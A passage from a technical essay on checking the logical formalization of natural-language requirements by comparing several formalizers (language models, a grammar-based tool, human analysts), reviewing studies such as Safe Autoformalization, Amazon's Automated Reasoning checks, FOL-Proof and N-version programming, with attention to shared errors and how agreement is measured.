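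With ten samples per problem, choosing a formula from the largest group instead of letting GPT-4 rank its own candidates raised accuracy from 37.5% to 42.0% on one set of problems and from 32.9% to 41.1% on another. The chosen formula was still wrong on more than half of the problems. GPT-4 is an old model, so current models would probably do better. Li, Wu and colleagues also added a second score, based on how similar each formula was to the original when translated back into English. This raised accuracy by another two or three percentage points. Using a stronger prover to compare the formulas made little difference.

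Other systems vote on answers instead of formulas. In *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model formalizes a logic puzzle several times, a solver works out the answer from each version, and the system picks the most common answer. On puzzles from the American law school admission test, this got 78% right with GPT-4, compared with 53% for the best earlier method of this kind. Part of the gain comes from discarding any formalization that leaves no option or several, since each puzzle has exactly one correct option. A requirement rarely comes with such an outside check. Two formalizations with different meanings can also give the same answer to one question, so counting answers hides some differences in interpretation. This hardly matters for a puzzle, but the formalization of a safety requirement has to be right in every situation the requirement covers.

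Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested the largest group on real requirements. They had Claude Opus 4.6 formalize each of 64 safety properties for Amazon's cloud services ten times. The ten samples all had the same meaning for 44 properties and differed in meaning for the other 20. To find out what each property actually allows, they deployed configurations that should satisfy it and others that should violate it. An expert then judged the formulas for the 20 properties on which the samples differed.

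The largest group's formula matched the expert's reference for 8 of the 20 properties, was too strict for 7, and was too permissive for 5. Disagreement worked well for finding requirements that need attention, since the largest group's formula was wrong in 12 of the 20 cases that disagreement flagged. That same error rate made voting a poor way to choose the right formula.

The paper gives no accuracy for the 44 unanimous properties, the ones where shared misreadings could go undetected. All the selection methods it compares return the same formula for each of them, so these properties could not help rank the methods. Even if the expert had checked all 44 and found no error, the true error rate for unanimous results could still have been nearly 7%.

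### A rule about logging

One of the 20 properties requires logging to be enabled for all methods of an "API stage". A stage is a deployed version of a programming interface, and its methods are the operations that other programs can request. The ten samples split into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Group | What the formula requires | A stage with no configured methods |
|---|---|---|
| Largest (4 samples) | Every configured method has logging | Allowed |
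| Second largest (3 samples) | At least one method, and every method has logging | Forbidden |

The largest group follows the usual convention in logic, where a statement about "all methods" is true if there are no methods. But on Amazon's cloud, a stage with no logging configured is a violation, so the second group is right. Acar and Goldweber give the entropy as 1.85 bits, which equals 1.28 with the natural logarithm used here. The entropy shows only that the samples disagree. The difference between the two formulas is more useful because it raises the question of whether a stage with no methods should pass.

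Their own method ignores group sizes and orders the formulas from strict to permissive. At each step, it asks a model whether the extra configurations allowed by the next, looser formula would still satisfy the property. If so, it moves on to that formula. This method chose the expert's reference for 18 of the 20 properties and a formula that was too strict for the other two. Concrete differences seem much easier to judge than whole formulas. When the same model had to judge each formula as a whole, the result matched the reference only 6 times. It was too permissive 5 times, and in another 6 cases the model rejected every formula.

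### What 76.3% measures

A larger study in the same paper used 192 statements: the original 64 properties and two altered versions of each. Of the 176 that produced usable formulas, 152 (86%) had several meanings and 24 had one. The prompt asked for ten *distinct* formalizations, which Acar and Goldweber say "manufactures diversity", so the 86% is not a reliable estimate of how many statements were ambiguous. With independent samples of the original properties, the share with several meanings was 31%.

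For the 152 statements with several meanings, the largest group agreed with the reference judgement 76.3% of the time. The reference was the set of formulas that the entailment method had chosen with Claude Opus 4.6, rather than a person, as its judge. A selection agreed if it was at least as strict as one of these formulas, so it could agree while forbidding far too much. For example, combining all ten candidates into one formula that enforces every condition produces agreement for all 152 statements. The figure therefore measures how often the largest group was no more permissive than the model's choice, not how often it was right.

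In 33 of the 152 cases, two or more groups tied for the largest, and in 14 of those all the groups were the same size. Leaving out the ties hardly changes the result, since the largest group agreed with the reference in 91 of the other 119 cases, or 76.5%. The 24 statements with one meaning again have no reported accuracy. The model produced only one meaning for each, even when prompted for ten different ones, which suggests a stable reading but doesn't show whether it was the intended one.

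For at least ten statements, every candidate was too permissive. A comparison would have shown that the candidates differed in meaning, but a user would have had no correct one to choose. There may be more such statements, because people inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

That model was also Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the formulas and judged the differences between them. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that the same misreading can occur in more than one of these roles. In one case, a property required data travelling to a file system to be encrypted, with the setting "ENABLED". The selected formula also accepted "enabled" in lower case, which does not turn encryption on. The judge had reasoned that the property didn't specify capitals.

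In the smaller study, where an expert could check the model's verdicts on finished selections, the model accepted the majority's formula in 75% of cases, while the expert accepted it in only 44%. This gap is a reason to be cautious about letting a model answer the questions that a tool like Kiro would otherwise put to the user.

### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules and a list of variables, each described in English. When the chatbot answers a customer, several models separately translate the question and answer using those variables. A solver compares the translations, and the service uses agreement between them both to certify translations and to find ambiguous ones. The solver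 then checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

The service gives each translated claim a confidence score, which is the share of models whose translations support it. By default, all the models must agree. If they don't, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and returns two competing versions with an example where they differ. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* suggests asking the customer what they meant or improving the descriptions of the variables.

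An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, measured the benefit of the extra translations. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 decisions. Of the answers, 377 were valid and 186 were invalid. The researchers had created most of the invalid ones by removing conditions from correct answers or reversing their conclusions. No person had corrected the translated policies.

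| | One translation | Two of three agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Share of valid answers approved | 28.0% | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Share of other answers approved | 4.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| "Soundness" | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The company's headline figure is a soundness of over 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. They recognize this and also report the share of valid answers that the service approves. They argue that the definition suits customers who want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval.

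The share of approvals that are wrong is more informative about how much evidence agreement provides. Requiring all three translations to agree lowered this share only from 7.8% to 5.6%, because the service made 17 fewer wrong approvals but also 148 fewer correct ones. Withholding the same number of approvals at random would have left about 14 wrong approvals, compared with the actual 10, and with so few errors that difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in soundness therefore comes from approving less.

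The ten remaining errors may come from shared misreadings of the answers or from a faulty formalization of the policy, and the published counts do not separate the two causes. The three redundant translations all rely on one formalization of the policy. If that formalization is wrong, three correct translations of an answer can agree and still lead to a wrong approval.

The models also share the variables and their descriptions, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. As with the timer in the valve example, a description can lead every model to the same error. The recommended description defines `tenureMonths` as the number of complete months of continuous employment. If the company's policy also counts earlier periods of employment, all the models would enter the same wrong number for an employee who left and came back, and the confidence score would be 1.0.

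Some errors arise because the policy has no variable for a relevant fact. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may judge the claim valid. Agreement between the models does not reveal this error, but the service will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, which would warn an attentive operator.

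Disagreement can also be a false alarm. If a policy has two variables with nearly the same meaning, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, models may choose different ones even when the customer's sentence is clear. An and colleagues found that revising the policy's variables often resolved such cases better than revising the answer.

In a small case study, people spent several hours correcting the formalization of an airline's refund policy. They noticed, for instance, that the policy didn't make clear whether a passenger whose flight was five hours late could claim a refund after taking it. On 62 test answers, the corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20. Requiring unanimous translations had not improved both. About two thirds of the tests had been available during the corrections, so the improvement may be overstated.

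### Training a model on agreed translations

Agreement among translations can also determine what a model is trained on. In Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 translates each training example ten times, and the researchers use the results to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. If the entropy is low, the smaller model is trained on a translation from the largest group. If it is intermediate, Claude chooses between the two largest groups. If it is high, the researchers merge the leading translations or drop the example.

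On FOLIO, a collection of English reasoning problems with reference formulas, the small model's single translations were right 44.1% of the time, compared with 39.9% after ordinary training on the large model's translations.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One random translation is right | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| The largest group of ten is right | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| At least one of ten is right | 17.6% | 31.5% |

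Choosing the largest group gains less than two percentage points either way. After training, about two thirds of the problems have no correct translation among the ten, so no selection method could succeed on them.

Training of this kind could make agreement weaker evidence that a translation is correct. Suppose a model gives one wrong translation of a sentence 60% of the time, the right one 30% of the time and another wrong one 10% of the time. Its entropy would be about 0.90, and a tool with the thresholds used above would ask the user. If the model is then trained on its most common translation until it gives that translation 95% of the time, the entropy drops to about 0.2 and the tool accepts the error. On sentences where the most common translation is right, the same training makes the model more accurate. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the remaining errors become harder to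 detect.

Hou and colleagues reduce this risk by using the largest group only when the entropy is low, but the large model's consistent misreadings would also have low entropy. They don't report how many of those lessons were wrong. Their results also don't show that the small model's translations became more uniform. The gap between one translation and the best of ten grew from 3.7 to 7.4 percentage points, which suggests that the samples still vary. Testing whether agreement became less trustworthy would require comparing how often unanimous translations are wrong before and after training.

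The large model and the small one are no longer separate formalizers, because the small one learned from the large one's translations. They may also share errors in their instructions. The prompt that Hou and colleagues print for FOLIO contains a worked example in which Rina "is either dependent on caffeine or a student, but not both". The accompanying formula means the opposite, that Rina is both or neither. If the large model repeated this error in all ten samples, the entropy would be zero, the method would accept the translation as a training example, and the small model would learn to make the same mistake.

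## Making formalizers less likely to share an error

Two formalizers share every mistake made before their work separated. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) find the same principle in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, under which steps that a project completes before the versions diverge remain a possible source of common errors. For a requirement, the steps lead from an expert's knowledge to what the expert says, then to a written text, a list of variables and a formula. Formalizers have fewer causes of error in common if the team splits their work earlier in this sequence.

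| What the team keeps separate | Common cause this removes | What the formalizers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification languages | Traps in one notation | Training, vocabulary, text |
| Kinds of formalizer | Training and habits | Vocabulary, text |
| Vocabularies | A misleading variable or description | Text |
| Source texts | Ambiguous or careless wording | What the expert said |
| Interviews | Questions that one interviewer forgot | The expert's own mistakes |

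The order of the rows rests more on argument than on measurement. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) found no statistical evidence for ranking such practices. An experiment could show how well a practice worked on one system, but not whether it would work on another. They consider simple separation of the teams the most important step. They also broadly accept the common view that the most threatening mistakes arise early, in requirements and high-level design, which is a reason to introduce differences at those stages.

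### Why the text cannot supply "only then"

Two engineers could write the same relief valve sentence and mean different things. One means that the valve opens only under the stated condition. The other runs a plant where operators also vent the vessel by hand before maintenance, so the valve may open at other times. They need different formulas, but a procedure that starts from the sentence alone cannot determine which engineer wrote it, so any formula it produces is wrong for one of them. Adding formalizers or languages doesn't change this, because every formalizer still starts from the same sentence.

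A formalizer who knows about pressure vessels might add "only then" as a guess, which would be right for the first engineer and wrong for the second. The guess is still useful if the other formalizer doesn't make it, because the team then has a reason to ask the engineer. Only the engineer's answer, which is new information, can settle the matter, and the other remedies can only make it more likely that somebody asks.

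### Different specification languages

John Kelly and Avizienis published the best-known test of different specification languages in 1983. Programmers wrote 18 versions of an airport scheduling program from specifications in OBJ, a formal algebraic language; PDL, a semi-formal language for describing program designs; and English. Knight and Leveson report that the experiment found 21 related faults. They object that one person wrote all three specifications, which Avizienis describes as "derived together". Having a single author may explain some of the faults.

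The failure rates say little about whether the languages helped. On 100 test cases, the average program failed 27% of the time and the average set of three failed 20% of the time, according to Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics. That looks like a poor return on three versions. But if three programs each fail 27% of the time and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on

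```
3 × 0.27² − 2 × 0.27³  =  0.18
```

of the cases. Voting gained little mainly because the individual programs were so unreliable. The test cases may also have been unusually difficult, and nobody tested whether the failures were independent.

A second language does remove errors that come from the notation, such as the forgotten "always" in linear temporal logic. A formalizer whose language applies rules at every step by default cannot make that slip, and so will expose it. Programming languages have a similar effect. van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification and found that pairs in different languages gave better protection. Earlier work by the same researchers, cited by Ashmore and colleagues, found that programmers were more likely to get a certain kind of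 loop wrong in C than in Pascal. According to *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, how much a project gains by requiring such differences is still an open question.

Bishop doubts that routinely using different specifications is worthwhile, because their effect on common design faults is uncertain and they may not mean the same thing. Bishop expects projects to use a single good specification method unless they can prove mathematically that the different specifications are equivalent. This objection is serious if programs built from the two specifications must run side by side, but a team comparing formalizations runs the equivalence check anyway and hopes to find mismatches. The team must first translate both languages into one logic, and a mistake in the translation can create or hide a difference.

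Bishop also reports that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete and ambiguous specifications. Some of the benefit credited to using several languages may therefore come from using one precise language.

### A grammar as the second formalizer

Much of the correlation between models' errors remains even when the models come from different companies. Pairing a model with a person probably reduces it more, and a process engineer may notice things that neither a programmer nor a model would. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use formalizers that differ even more, comparing a language model's formula with readings that a program derives from a grammar.

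The program first parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large computer grammar that linguists built by hand. If a phrase can attach to more than one part of the sentence, the grammar gives several analyses. A second tool works out the possible orders in which words such as "every", "some" and "not" can apply. Fixed rules then turn each result into a formula in first-order logic. For "Every student read a book", this gives one formula in which the students may have read different books and another in which they all read the same one.

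Finally, the solver Z3 compares the model's formula with each reading. FOL-Proof certifies the formula if it is equivalent to any of them. It rejects the formula only if the search was complete and every reading that the rules can translate differs from it. FOL-Proof abstains if the search runs out of time or Z3 gives no answer.

To test FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz built 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, half of which had one deliberate error in the formula. FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly. The best language model they tried as a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones. It is a small, old model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current leading model would do.

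The drawback is that the rules cover only a limited part of English, and a long sentence can have thousands of parses. On one established set of reasoning problems, FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the correct formulas. When Clark and Katz answered a problem only if every sentence in it had a certified formula, they answered 26% to 70% of the problems, depending on the set, and got all of those right.

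Because the grammar was not derived from the text used to train language models, it should not have the same tendencies. But Clark and Katz used a language model to help write the translation rules for each set of problems, so an error in the rules could match an error in the formulas. They also tested the rules partly on cases from the same sets, and the results may be better than they would be on new material.

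A certificate also shows only that a formula matches some permitted reading, which may not be the intended one. FOL-Proof accepted formulas meaning "no A is P" for sentences of the form "Some A is not P". Clark and Katz point out that the grammar allows this reading but that speakers would not normally intend it. If two models chose it, both would receive certificates.

Showing the user the list of readings might work better for finding shared misreadings. The grammar produces the alternatives regardless of which is most natural, so if every model has chosen the same one of two readings, the user could still see an example of the other. The list would also contain many readings that nobody intends, which somebody would have to discard.

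A tool like FOL-Proof cannot catch the missing "only then". Its logic has no numbers or time, so a simpler example is "Every valve under high pressure is open." If the engineer also means that all other valves are shut, the correct formula contains a condition that is not in the sentence, so it will not match any reading from the grammar. FOL-Proof would reject that formula and certify one that omits the condition.

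### Separate vocabularies and source texts

If each formalizer chooses variables independently, a misleading description of a timer cannot mislead them both. Someone must then map one set of variables onto the other, ideally someone other than the formalizers. Otherwise, a formalizer who misread the text may write a mapping that makes the other formula agree with the misreading.

The team can find ambiguities before anyone writes a mapping by comparing the two lists of variables. In the dialysis example, one formalizer might define a volume for the current bolus and the other a volume for the whole treatment. The team would then see that "infused volume" is ambiguous. But both formalizers took their variables from the same text, so neither list is likely to contain something the text never mentions.

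Using separate source texts removes another common cause of error, the shared wording. Two analysts could each write down what the engineer told them, and each formalizer could work from a different version. Avizienis treats two or more distinct specifications derived from the same user requirements as the limiting case of required diversity. In the NASA experiment, 15 of 20 teams made the same mistake after reading the same passage about failed sensors. A second writer would probably have worded the passage differently, and the teams that read that version might have disagreed with the others.

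If both analysts work from the same meeting, however, anything the engineer found too obvious to mention there will be missing from both texts.

### Separate interviews

A separate interview gives each analyst a new chance to ask when the valve must stay shut. Suppose two analysts each have an independent 30% chance of thinking of this question.

| Who asks | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both analysts | 9% | Both formulas include "only then" |
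| One analyst | 42% | The check reveals the difference |
| Neither | 49% | Both formulas omit it |

The omission would survive 70% of the time with one interview and 49% of the time with two. If all the formalizers worked from one interview and none of them guessed what was missing, adding more formalizers would leave the rate at 70%.

Analysts who learned the same method or use the same checklist tend to forget the same questions. A team could reduce this by giving them different tasks, such as having one analyst ask what the system must do and the other what it must never do. The second analyst would be much more likely to hear that the valve must not open at 2 bar. Neither should see the other's notes until both formalizations are finished. The engineer may still repeat the explanation from the first interview, so it helps to start the second interview with a different question.

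Experiments have hardly tested this remedy. The study of student teams that modelled an electronic toy came closest, because each team asked the document's author its own questions and received private answers. But all the teams started from the same document.

Separate interviews also don't correct the expert's own mistakes. If the engineer has the wrong pressure limit in mind, both analysts will record it. Bishop makes the same criticism of software diversity, which can end in "high conformity to the wrong specification". Bishop suggests adding differences at the level of the whole system, such as a second protective system that works in another way. In a formalization project, the team could ask the engineer for a second requirement about the system's purpose, such as that the vessel must not lose gas during normal operation. A valve that opens at start-up and never closes would violate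 that requirement, even if everybody had forgotten "only then" in the first one.

### Answering questions without spreading mistakes

Formalizers will have questions about the source text, and the answers can make their work less independent. The procedure that Avizienis and colleagues developed at UCLA is designed to control this. The programming teams are not allowed to communicate with each other. They send written questions to a coordinating team, which consults experts and replies either to the team that asked or to all the teams. The coordinators keep all the messages, so that if two programs have related faults, someone can search the record for a "fault leak", a route by which one team's mistake could have reached another. When a question reveals a fault in the specification, the coordinators send every team a correction and later check that each has acted on it.

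UCLA's six-language experiment was the first to use this procedure. The two specification faults shared between its programs came from lapses in the procedure, which the researchers then revised. The next experiment, by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, reused the aircraft landing problem with a corrected specification. *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993) describes a project with 40 students in 15 teams. Bishop reports that no specification faults were found after acceptance testing, and that 11 of the 12 finished programs had no known faults.

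The procedure may explain only part of the result. Earlier teams had already exposed problems in the specification, and the acceptance tests were far more extensive than in previous experiments. The launch interceptor experiment also used written questions and broadcast corrections, and Knight and Leveson describe its communication rules as identical to UCLA's. The tests also would not reveal a misreading that the test writers shared.

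A good initial specification makes the procedure much easier to run. Bishop contrasts an average of 150 questions per team in the NASA experiment with 11 per team at Iowa. The gap may be smaller, because Lauterbach counted only 242 questions from all 20 NASA teams, or about 12 each.

Broadcasting a wrong answer can lead formalizers to make the same error. Suppose a sentence has one tempting wrong reading, which each formalizer chooses independently with probability θ. Without a broadcast, two formalizers share the misreading with probability θ². If the coordinators broadcast an answer that is wrong with probability *w*, and both formalizers follow it, they share the misreading with probability *w*. The broadcast therefore reduces shared misreadings only if *w* is less than θ².

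If half of formalizers misread a sentence, broadcasting an answer about it helps as long as fewer than 25% of such answers are wrong. If only 10% misread it, broadcasting helps only when fewer than 1% of the answers are wrong. Broadcasting therefore makes sense for the hardest sentences, especially if the answer comes from the engineer. It is much riskier when a coordinator settles a minor doubt by rereading the text.

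A team that only needs formulas can avoid most of this risk by asking each formalizer to write a first version and list any doubts before anyone receives an answer. The team then compares the formulas and puts the differences and doubts to the engineer. With whole programs, the teams might have to rewrite a lot of code afterward, but a formula is quick to change.

### Estimating how many ambiguities nobody reported

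The separate lists of doubts also help to estimate how many ambiguities both teams missed. Suppose team A reports 20 suspected ambiguities and team B reports 15, with 10 in common. B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests that B finds about half of all the ambiguities. B's 15 reports would then be half of the total:

```
estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30
```

The teams reported 25 different ambiguities between them, so about five remain unreported. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Even if the teams notice ambiguities independently of one another, the true total could plausibly be as high as 36.

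The teams' lists are unlikely to be independent. Some ambiguities are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low. Suppose a document has 20 obvious ambiguities that a team has an 80% chance of noticing, and 40 subtle ones that it has a 10% chance of noticing.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the document | 20 | 40 | 60 |
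| Reported by each team, on average | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Reported by both, on average | 12.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30, which is half the true number. The error depends on the covariance between the two teams' chances of noticing each ambiguity, the quantity that Littlewood and Miller used for programs:

```
estimate ≈ true total × ab / (ab + covariance)
```

Here *a* and *b* are the average proportions of ambiguities that the two teams notice. If the covariance is positive, the estimate is too low. An ambiguity that neither team could notice has no effect on the estimate, so the missing "only then" would not be among the five.

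The estimate works only if the lists are independent. If the coordinators broadcast team A's questions, team B has no reason to report the same problems, and the smaller overlap makes the estimate too high. Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same ambiguity, and remove reports of sentences that are in fact clear. Despite these problems, an estimate well above the number of ambiguities reported is a useful warning that the document needs more work, though a low estimate does not prove that the document is clear.

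### What else the effort could buy

Cost was one of the main objections to N-version programming, because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments compared the method with other ways of spending the money, such as more thorough testing or formal verification. Littlewood and colleagues see clear evidence that several versions are somewhat more reliable than one, but that doesn't show they are better than one version developed with the whole budget.

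Knight and Leveson name one exception, a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson. Bishop reports that comparing programs in that study found 123 of 270 faults, as many as any other method. On the launch interceptor programs, comparison found 18 of 27 faults, the same number as methods that took more work. Comparison therefore finds faults in general about as well as other methods do. But Shimeall and Leveson also found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made programs fail together, so the methods that take less work may all miss much the same errors.

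The earlier example of a misleading text allows a rough comparison between adding a second formalization and having the engineer review the first. Each formalizer is wrong 10% of the time, and the text causes half of those errors. A second formalization catches nearly all the other half, leaving undetected errors in about 5.1% of requirements. If the team instead spends the same effort on the engineer's review, using concrete behaviours such as an open valve at 2 bar, and the review catches a proportion *r* of the errors, 10% × (1 − *r*) remain. The review is therefore better if it catches more than about 49% of the errors. A reviewer who has only the source text would not do as well, since the text would probably mislead the reviewer too.

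Redundancy also helps more when the individual versions are better. Bishop calculates that a majority vote among three programs is no safer than a single program if each has a 50% chance of being fault-free. If the chance is 90%, the vote cuts the risk by a factor of about 3, and at 99% by a factor of about 30. These figures assume that a fault in one program doesn't make a fault in another more likely, so they overstate the benefit when the requirement's text is misleading. Still, they suggest that a team should improve its requirements and formalizers before adding more formalizers.

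Shape of Code notes that language models have made it much cheaper to create several programs from one specification, and the same is true of formulas. A second machine-written formalization is therefore worth having even if it catches only slips. But the engineer's time is still limited, and the team has to divide it between settling the differences that the check reports and answering questions about formulas that agree. If all of it goes to the differences, nobody will question cases where the formulas agree, such as the valve at 2 bar.
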